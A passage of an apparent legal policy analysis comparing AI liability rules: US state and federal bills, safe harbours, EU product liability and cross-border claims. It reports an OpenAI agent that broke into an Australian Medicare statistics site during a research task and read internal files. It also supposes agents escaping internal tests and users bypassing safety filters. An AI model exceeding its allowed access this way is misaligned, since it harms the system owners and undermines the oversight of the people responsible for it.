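After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that Anthropic saw in SB 1047. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

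| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million each | $3 million each |
| State can recover damages under the law | Yes | No | No |
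| Victims can sue for damages under the law | No | No | No |

New York's legislature had originally gone further, prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and setting penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a model with $100 million of training compute. The negotiated version of New York's bill cut both maximum penalties by 90% and dropped the prohibition.

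SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to meet its publishing and reporting duties, mislead the public about catastrophic risk, or break their own frameworks. A developer could publish a framework with weak safeguards, follow it honestly and report its accidents on time without owing a penalty, even if a more careful company would never have released the model. If that model helped someone kill 2,000 people, the victims' families would have to show under negligence law that the release was careless.

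The disclosures could still help victims sue. Their lawyers could compare the developer's published framework with those of its rivals, much as SB 1047 would have had courts do. Breaking its own framework might cost a developer only $1 million in penalties, but it could also give a jury good evidence of negligence. Neither law guarantees compliant developers protection from such suits. Another California bill, SB 813, would have offered it to developers with an approved safety certificate.

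## Should following safety rules protect a developer from lawsuits?

SB 813 began as a safe harbour for AI companies. Other bills also include safe harbours, but they differ greatly in how much protection they give and how much safety they require in return.

### Five degrees of protection

Suppose that in the hospital case an independent auditor had approved the developer's filter a month before release. Users still learned to bypass the filter within days, and the developer left it unrepaired for weeks. The effect of the audit on the families' negligence claim would depend on the form of protection, from weakest to strongest:

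| Protection | Effect on the families' claim |
|---|---|
| Compliance as evidence | The jury hears about the audit but can still find the developer careless. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer was careful until the families offer evidence against it. |
| Complete defence | The developer wins if it proves that it met the conditions, even if it was careless in other ways. |
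| Immunity | The judge can dismiss the suit at the start, often before the families see any internal documents. |
| Pre-emption | Federal law removes the state-law claim, sometimes even against a developer that broke the federal rules. |

The weakest form of protection is close to existing law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing a weather warning that a working radio would have received. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A jury could likewise find an AI developer careless even if the developer took the same precautions as its rivals.

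Pre-emption varies the most, because Congress can displace every state claim on a subject or only those that would hold a developer to a stricter standard than the federal rules do. In the second case, the families could still sue a developer that had broken the federal rules.

### California's certificates

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that government license private bodies to set safety standards for frontier AI. Developers could volunteer for regular audits, and those that passed would owe nothing in tort when someone misused their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In the hospital case, the families would have to show that leaving the filter broken was gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. If the model had attacked the hospital on its own during an internal test, nobody would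 have misused it, so the families could sue as they can now.

The first version of state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 used the same idea but protected companies more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a certificate in force at the time of the injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have protected even reckless developers, as well as businesses that used the certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

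The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* defended the plan because it would give developers predictability and reward them for acting early. The Judiciary Committee answered that a certified developer would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. It also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

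McNerney then replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which plaintiffs could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That version would have protected developers very little, because plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to offer evidence of carelessness. In the hospital case, the records of the broken filter would probably have been enough. The presumption would not have helped against strict liability.

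By January 2026, the bill's main provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included even the presumption. TechNet, a trade group, complained that the plan now lacked "clear incentives". The bill's supporters changed too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records support from several AI safety groups in July and opposition from technology trade associations.

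Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer is sued over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

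Only those words remain from the original defence, and they add little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the Judiciary Committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards. The clause might stop a judge from excluding an audit, but that could also help the families if the auditor had warned that the filter was weak.

### The Illinois shield

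Illinois considered a much stronger form of protection in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. One was a protocol describing how it tested for and reduced the risk of such harms. The other was a report, published with each new model, that summarised the test results and what the developer had done about them.

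The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. "Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

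These conditions produce odd results:

- The hospital attack killed eleven people, so the families could sue for negligence as they can now.
- If the same attack had killed 150 people, their families could still sue, because a human criminal directed it.
- If an agent had attacked the hospitals without human direction and killed 150 people, the families would have had to prove recklessness or intent.
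- If a novice had used the model in a biological attack that killed 2,000 people, those families would also have had to prove recklessness or intent.

Under the Illinois bill, a developer would therefore have been liable for carelessly enabling a small biological attack but not a massacre. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does the opposite, imposing strict liability from roughly the level of harm at which the Illinois bill would have ended liability for carelessness.

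The bill required little in return. A developer wrote its own protocol, which had to cover listed topics but did not have to meet a minimum level of safety. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so ignoring a broken filter afterwards would not have violated that condition, though it might have been reckless. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by agreeing with a federal agency to have its models evaluated. Compliance with a similar law in another state also counted, so a company that already obeyed California's SB 53 might have gained the shield without doing anything new.

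The exception also gave developers a reason not to look for dangers, because their own test results could help prove recklessness. The disclosure rules would have only partly offset this. A developer that promised a test and skipped it before release could lose the shield, but developers could respond by promising fewer tests.

OpenAI backed SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. Backing the bill was a change for OpenAI, which had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill never left committee, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

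WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which resembles the California and New York disclosure laws. Unlike California's law, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Illinois could simply require developers to disclose their tests and accept audits, which weakens the argument that legislators must offer a liability shield to get them to do so.

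### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a narrower federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI in work for a client and the AI makes an error that harms the client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a description of its tests and limits. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill.

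The RISE Act would not affect the hospital case, because the criminal was not a professional serving a client. It would affect a case in which a hospital doctor relied on a model that recommended a fatal dose. The patient's family could sue the doctor but not a developer that had merely been careless. Protecting the developer makes sense when the doctor could have spotted the mistake, and the required disclosures would help doctors judge when to trust the model. The protection is less reasonable when thousands of doctors rely on a model with a fault that only the developer could have found.

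### Shields in other industries

Vaccine makers have one of the strongest protections from lawsuits in American law. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove companies out of the market, and one remaining maker of a childhood vaccine estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress barred many of these suits and set up a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that has paid injured people more than $5 billion without requiring proof of fault. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that this would leave nobody to make manufacturers adopt safer designs as science advanced.

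The bargain kept vaccines available and paid many victims, but it worked alongside a federal agency that must approve each vaccine. SB 3444 offered developers a liability shield without a fund to pay victims or an agency to approve models. AI companies also don't seem to be leaving the market because of lawsuits.

The quality of the fund also matters. A separate law, the PREP Act of 2005, protects companies that make vaccines and treatments for a pandemic. Its compensation programme has paid very few of the thousands of people who filed claims over COVID-19 products.

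Courts can tie protection to the rigour of a government review, as the Supreme Court has done with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Court held that federal law pre-empted his state claims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the device in detail for safety and effectiveness. It noted that such reviews took an average of 1,200 hours. In the earlier case of *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had gone through a much shorter check, which took an average of 20 hours and focused mainly on whether a device resembled older ones.

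A regulator's approval can become outdated, even if its review was thorough. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for a musician who lost her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The Court reasoned that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially as new risks appear after approval. That reasoning fits AI well, because users often discover only after a model's release what it can do and how to defeat its safeguards.

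Michigan went further than federal law in 1995 by giving drug makers an almost complete defence if the FDA had approved the drug. The law kept most Michigan patients from suing over Vioxx, a painkiller linked to heart attacks. Merck, its maker, agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims elsewhere. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to private certification. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to approve an anti-terrorism product or service. Approval limits the company's liability after an attack. A further certificate creates a presumption that the company is protected, which plaintiffs can overcome only by proving that it committed fraud or wilful misconduct when applying. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that the law protected it because its security contractor held a certificate.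 The parties settled for about $800 million before a court ruled on that argument, so the law's protection has had little testing in a real disaster.

Several states have also created safe harbours for cybersecurity. Under Ohio's 2018 law, a company can defend itself against some suits over stolen data if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised standard. The company must maintain the programme, which is a stricter condition than publishing a plan. But nobody seems to have shown that these laws reduced breaches. Frontier AI safety also doesn't yet have the kind of established standards that these laws rely on.

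### What a developer would do for a shield

Negligence law can leave a developer unsure which precautions a court would require. A safe harbour could solve this problem by having a certifier tell the developer in advance. In the earlier example, the developer worth $500 billion would spend $400 million a year to halve its risk of a $10 trillion disaster, but only if it knew that a court would require the precaution.

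The value of the shield limits what a certifier can demand. That developer's total expected liability is $0.5 billion a year, so it would pay at most that much for complete protection. It would accept the $400 million condition but refuse the $2 billion precaution. A shield like the one in SB 3444 would have been worth almost as much to the developer as complete protection, unless it feared a finding of recklessness, but the bill would have required only two documents in exchange.

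A developer with complete protection from lawsuits can't reduce its liability further by exceeding the standard. Suppose its approved filter leaves a 4% chance of a hospital attack that does $100 million of harm, and $500,000 of extra monitoring would halve that chance. The monitoring would prevent $2 million of expected harm, but a fully protected developer would save nothing by paying for it. If compliance counted only as evidence, a jury could consider the developer's failure to buy the monitoring.

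This is a good reason to treat private certificates only as evidence until the standards improve. The case for a complete defence would be stronger if a regulator had examined the particular model, could order its withdrawal when new dangers appeared, and had a fund to pay victims. Legislators could also limit the defence to risks that the reviewers had tested, so that approval for biological safety wouldn't protect a developer against a cyberattack claim.

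### What federal bills would do to state claims

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal bill on catastrophic risk. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits. The very largest would also need regular assessments by government-licensed private organisations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

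The bill would stop states from enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. But it preserves "generally applicable laws" and other requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". Negligence law applies to everyone, so the families in the hospital case could almost certainly still sue.

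A developer might argue that a verdict against it for hiding test results creates a new disclosure duty, since the Supreme Court treated tort duties as "requirements" in *Riegel*. The exception for general laws should defeat that argument, but it would not protect the ARCH Act, which applies only to frontier developers. The Act might survive anyway, because making a developer pay for deaths doesn't require it to disclose, audit or report anything.

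Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, the bill would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Plaintiffs would lose the disclosures those laws require but gain federal ones, which could be more useful. For the very largest developers, an assessor would have to judge whether the planned fixes were adequate. If the assessor had told the developer that the hospital filter was inadequate and the developer had released the model anyway, the families would have strong evidence of carelessness. The bill's section on state law does not make the assessor's approval a defence.

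The assessors themselves would get very strong protection. A licensed organisation would be immune from suits over harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act.

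As in SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An assessor that carelessly approved a model might therefore be immune if the model contributed to 2,000 deaths, but not if it contributed to eleven. There is a practical case for some protection, because a small auditing firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work if one mistake could ruin it. But the public would then depend mainly on the government's power to revoke licences. Fathom (2026) supports the bill partly because of that power, and argues that it would hold both developers and their assessors accountable.

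Anthropic has also called for independent evaluators. Under a framework it released in June 2026, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators would state in a published review whether they disagreed with a developer's main claims about risk. Such reviews would give a jury more independent evidence than the developer's own account.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would pre-empt some state AI laws and create new claims against developers. But the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the draft would let states give more protection than the federal law does, and thinks its general savings clause may leave many state laws in place. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm wrote in late March 2026.

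Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and Trahan is a cosponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the House might combine the bill with other AI bills for a vote in December.

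That combination could matter more for damages claims than the FRONTIER Act alone. Saxena reports that the broader package Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June would pre-empt state laws on how developers build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would spare privacy, consumer-protection and civil rights laws that apply generally. Ordinary negligence suits would probably survive if the final text also spared general tort law, but a state law that imposed strict liability for training a frontier model, as the ARCH Act would, might still be pre-empted.

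## What did Europe propose, and what remains after the withdrawal?

The European Union considered imposing strict liability for AI and making fault easier to prove, but adopted neither proposal. The European Commission drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on. They did agree to reform the law on defective products, which covers some AI disasters. The 27 national legal systems govern the rest.

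### Parliament's plan

In October 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25 to adopt *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution that asked the Commission for a new law and included a draft. According to *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*, the resolution drew mainly on a report by Axel Voss, a German member.

Under the draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would have been strictly liable for the harm it caused. Operators included companies that controlled part of the risk by continuously supplying data and technical support for a system. A developer running a model on its own servers could have counted as an operator, unless product liability law already covered the developer. Operators would have had to carry insurance, and the Commission would have kept a list of high-risk systems.

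The draft also capped compensation, at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Everyone harmed by the same "operation" of a system would have had to share these amounts. If a court treated the hospital attack as one operation, the eleven families would have received about €182,000 each. The families of 2,000 people killed in a biological attack would have received €1,000 each. Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for such cases, but didn't require them to. The caps would have removed almost all of a developer's liability for a catastrophe, though they might have been suitable for smaller accidents, such as a delivery robot injuring a pedestrian.

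For systems not on the high-risk list, Parliament wanted courts to presume that the operator was at fault, and national law would have set the amount of compensation. The families might therefore have recovered far more if the Commission had left the model off the list.

### Why the Commission asked for less

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive*. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. The proposal would have kept the existing basis of liability and changed only how victims could prove fault and causation.

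The Commission had considered adding strict liability and compulsory insurance for the riskiest uses. Citizens, consumer groups and academics who answered its consultation strongly supported this, but most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. In leaving these measures out, the Commission also cited differences between national legal traditions. It argued, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that AI products capable of endangering the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market".

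The Commission promised to reconsider strict liability, but only seven years after the directive took effect, which was five years after the deadline for national laws. That was a long time to wait, given how quickly AI was changing.

### One claim, with and without the directive

Suppose a hospital's AI system decides on its own how long emergency patients wait. It puts a woman who is having a heart attack near the back of the queue, and she dies. The developer had trained the system on too few women's records, which breached the data-quality rules in the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI. Her husband sues the developer for negligence.

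He has to prove that the developer was at fault, that this fault produced the low ranking, and that the ranking caused her death. Without the directive, he might never see the training records, since courts in many European countries order much less disclosure than American courts. Even with the records, he would have to show that better data would have changed this ranking. That could require an expert to explain how the model reached its answer.

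Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped injured people get the developer's records. If the developer refused a request for them, an injured person could have gone to court, even before suing, with enough facts to make the claim plausible. The judge could have ordered the developer to disclose whatever was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer disobeyed the order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the records were meant to prove.

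Under Article 4, once he had established the breach and shown that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, the court would have presumed that it did. The developer could have rebutted that presumption, for example by showing that a properly trained version ranked her just as low. It could also have avoided the presumption by showing that he had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link himself. He would still have had to prove that earlier treatment would have saved her.

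The directive would have done much less for victims of frontier AI disasters. Article 3 covered only high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines mostly by their intended use, such as sorting patients or job applicants. A general-purpose model doesn't count as high-risk just because it is powerful. For systems that weren't high-risk, Article 4 applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the causal link.

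The presumption also covered the wrong causal link for most cases of misuse. In the hospital attack, a court could have presumed that the broken filter led the model to help the criminal, but the families would still have had to prove that the criminal needed that help. The Commission also excluded harm that a person causes after considering an AI system's information or advice, which would probably have ruled out claims over a shooting planned with a chatbot.

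### How the proposal failed

Negotiators waited for the AI Act, which became law in 2024. In the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), staff then revised the proposal to match the Act. That September, Parliament's research service published an impact study by the law professor Philipp Hacker. He found that the Commission had not examined strict liability properly, and recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software and making it a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

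Hacker wanted a broader law, but support was weakening even for the Commission's narrower proposal. Technology companies and several governments doubted that Europe needed it in addition to the AI Act and the new product liability rules. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

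Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West" approach that would benefit only big technology companies. The trade group CCIA Europe welcomed the withdrawal. In April 2025, consumer and civil society groups asked the Commission to start work on new AI liability rules. Many consumer advocates had thought the original proposal too weak because victims would still have had to prove fault.

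Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, made a similar criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament published in July 2025. He thought that making fault easier to prove would still leave victims with expensive lawsuits and businesses with different rules in each country. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, under which one operator, identified in advance, would be liable to victims, similar to the channelling of liability in nuclear law. But if legislators used the AI Act's definition of high risk, the plan would not cover many of the disasters that a general-purpose model could cause.

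### The law that survived

Along with the failed directive, the Commission proposed new rules on defective products, which did pass. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. The directive treats software as a product, and its preamble says that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. American courts still disagree on whether software is a product.

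The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording left out products released on 9 December, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added them. Older models stay under the 1985 law unless someone substantially modifies them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A victim who has sued and presented a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim can ask the court to presume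 that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, by showing that this is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

For an injured person, this is better than the withdrawn proposal in most respects, because there is no need to prove fault. But the directive has four important limits:

- Only individuals can claim, although heirs and insurers can take over their claims.
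- It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss counts only if it results from one of these.
- A manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available.
- Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

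The defence for undiscoverable defects could matter a lot for frontier AI, since developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it. But the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the developer knew. A developer that avoids looking for dangers therefore could not use the defence if a published test would have revealed the defect. Member states can also remove the defence for specific kinds of products when the public interest justifies it, so a government could try to remove it for frontier models.

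The open-source exemption protects a university that publishes a model's weights for research, but not a company that builds a commercial product on them. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large developer that gives away its weights to attract business, because that depends on whether the developer is acting commercially.

The directive also forbids member states from capping liability. The old law allowed caps, and Germany limited total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect to €85 million. Member states therefore can't offer AI developers a nuclear-style cap on these claims.

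### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By September only three had finished: Hungary in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia in June and July 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but published no draft (Baird, 2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

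A missed deadline can hurt victims, because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. They would have to persuade a judge to read the old national law in line with the new rules, or sue their government for the delay.

The national laws already differ, for example on non-material harm such as pain and suffering, according to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions. Courts will have to decide how much evidence makes a defect "likely", which could determine the outcome of many AI cases.

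### The hospital attack in Budapest

Suppose the hospital attack happens in Hungary, with a model released there after the new rules took effect. The eleven families can claim compensation because their relatives died, and they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. They can ask for the developer's records of the filter, and the court will presume a defect if the developer refuses to produce them.

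The developer's best argument is that the model was not defective. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, but the explanation of the malfunction presumption refers to lawful behaviour. Here, a criminal had to defeat a safeguard to use the model this way. The families could reply that the public is entitled to expect a model with known hacking abilities to have a filter that lasts more than a few days. They could add that the developer controlled the model and failed to supply a repair, so it couldn't escape liability by showing that the filter had worked on the day of release.

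The developer would also point out that information isn't a product under the directive. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a reader had injured herself by following its mistaken health advice. The ruling could help the developer if the model only explained how to break in, though the families would say that they were suing over software with a faulty safeguard. It would help much less if the model carried out the attack itself.

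If the families prove a defect and its link to the deaths, they could collect their whole $100 million from the developer. Neither the criminal's role nor the hospital group's failure to repair known flaws reduces what the developer owes them. The hospital group couldn't claim under the directive, because it is a company.

Unlike American products liability law, the directive might cover an agent that escapes from a developer's internal test. It treats companies that make a product for their own use as manufacturers, and it covers a product's first commercial use in the Union even if nobody sells it. But the developer must put the model to use in the Union, so a test in California might fall outside the directive even if the agent killed people in Budapest.

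### A €5 billion loss with no injuries

Suppose an AI agent freezes a payment network for a week. Businesses lose €4 billion and households lose €1 billion, but nobody is hurt and no property or data is damaged. The directive gives none of them a claim, because companies can't use it and the households have lost only money.

The outcome then depends on national law. In France, anyone whose fault causes damage must generally pay for it, and financial loss counts if it is certain and direct enough. A French shop could sue a careless developer for lost sales, though it would have to prove fault and causation without the help the withdrawn directive might have given. German negligence law mainly protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, so a German shop would usually need to show that the developer had broken a law meant to protect it from such a loss, or had harmed it deliberately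 in an especially wrongful way. The directive would not have changed that, because it left each country to decide which losses count.

National law also governs most claims against a company that only uses someone else's AI, as well as negligence claims over undiscoverable defects or non-commercial open models. Member states can't write stricter rules than the directive's for defective products, but they can impose liability on other grounds. The preamble gives the example of strict liability for operators who cause harm with genetically engineered organisms. Some countries could make whoever runs a frontier model strictly liable in the same way while others did not. The Commission proposed common rules in 2022 partly to prevent such differences.

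## What happens when the harm crosses a border?

The Budapest families could rely on rules that all EU members have agreed to. Most countries have no such agreement with the United States, where several leading frontier developers are based. If an American model harms people abroad, the victims can try to sue the developer, and their government can try to bring a claim against the American government, but the two claims are difficult for different reasons.

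### The break-in at Medicare

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

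Nobody appears to have claimed compensation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). In November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Government sources had thought from the start that OpenAI probably hadn't broken Australian law, according to an ABC report relayed in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

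A prosecution would be hard because Australian hacking offences require intention or knowledge. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't have intention or knowledge. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove what the company intended or knew. The Australian government is now considering an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

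### Suing at home

Suppose the agent had gone on to corrupt records at hospitals in Sydney, and eleven patients had died. Their families could sue in Australia or California.

Australian courts can generally hear a claim against a foreign company if some of the damage occurred in Australia. OpenAI could ask the court to halt the case on the ground that Australia was a "clearly inappropriate forum", the test the country's High Court adopted in *Voth v. Manildra Flour Mills* (1990). That would be difficult to show because eleven people died in Sydney.

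The court would then apply the law of the place where the wrong happened, which may not be where the victims were hurt. In *Voth*, an accountant's allegedly careless work in Missouri had cost an Australian business money, and the High Court placed the wrong in Missouri. OpenAI could similarly argue that any carelessness in supervising its agent happened in California. The families might not mind, especially if California had made frontier developers strictly liable, because Australia's High Court abandoned the separate strict liability rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* in 1994 and left such cases to negligence.

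If the families won, they could collect from any assets OpenAI held in Australia. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships with planned data centres there, but other companies may own the buildings and equipment. Otherwise the families would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. California has a statute for this, but it requires judges to refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. The statute also excludes fines and penalties, so Australia's planned AI regulator would probably have to collect its penalties from assets outside California.

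A treaty might make foreign judgments easier to enforce in the United States, but the country has signed the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention without ratifying it. Even under that convention, a judgment for death or injury usually qualifies for enforcement only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court decided the case. A developer sued abroad would argue that the judgment doesn't meet this condition because the developer's act took place on servers in California.

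Claims over what a model writes face a further barrier. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, but did not proceed. If he had won in Australia, he might not have been able to enforce the judgment in the United States. A 2010 American law bars courts there from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech at least as well as American law does, or the claimant would also have won under American law.

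### Suing in California

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's courts clearly have jurisdiction over it. They can still decline to hear a case if a court elsewhere is better placed to do so. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the families of Norwegian and Swedish patients sued a Californian company over heart valves it had made. California's highest court upheld an order halting the suits so that Scandinavian courts could hear them. The company had promised to accept those courts' jurisdiction and pay any final judgment. A similar promise from OpenAI would remove much of the difficulty of enforcing a foreign judgment, but foreign plaintiffs would lose the chance to put their case to an American jury.

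OpenAI's request to move the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada will test how a federal court in California treats foreign victims of a frontier model. A judge who kept the Sydney case would still have to compare California's interests with Australia's before choosing which law to apply.

Australia could also sue in the United States over the actual intrusion. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects some computers abroad, and it lets some hacking victims recover the cost of responding to the hack if their losses reach $5,000. A claim under the Act would avoid the economic-loss rule. But the Act requires intentional access, so Australia would face the same difficulty that Hattie sees in a prosecution.

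### Can Australia claim against the United States?

The leading precedent concerns a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid $428,000 in all. In its final award in 1941, the tribunal held that no country may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal also limited how the smelter could operate.

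The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, developed this principle in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles apply to lawful activities that could cause significant harm in another country, including those with a low probability of causing a disaster. Governments should authorise such activities in advance, have the risks assessed, notify the countries likely to be affected and take all appropriate measures to prevent harm. This is a duty to be diligent, so an accident can happen even when a government has fulfilled it.

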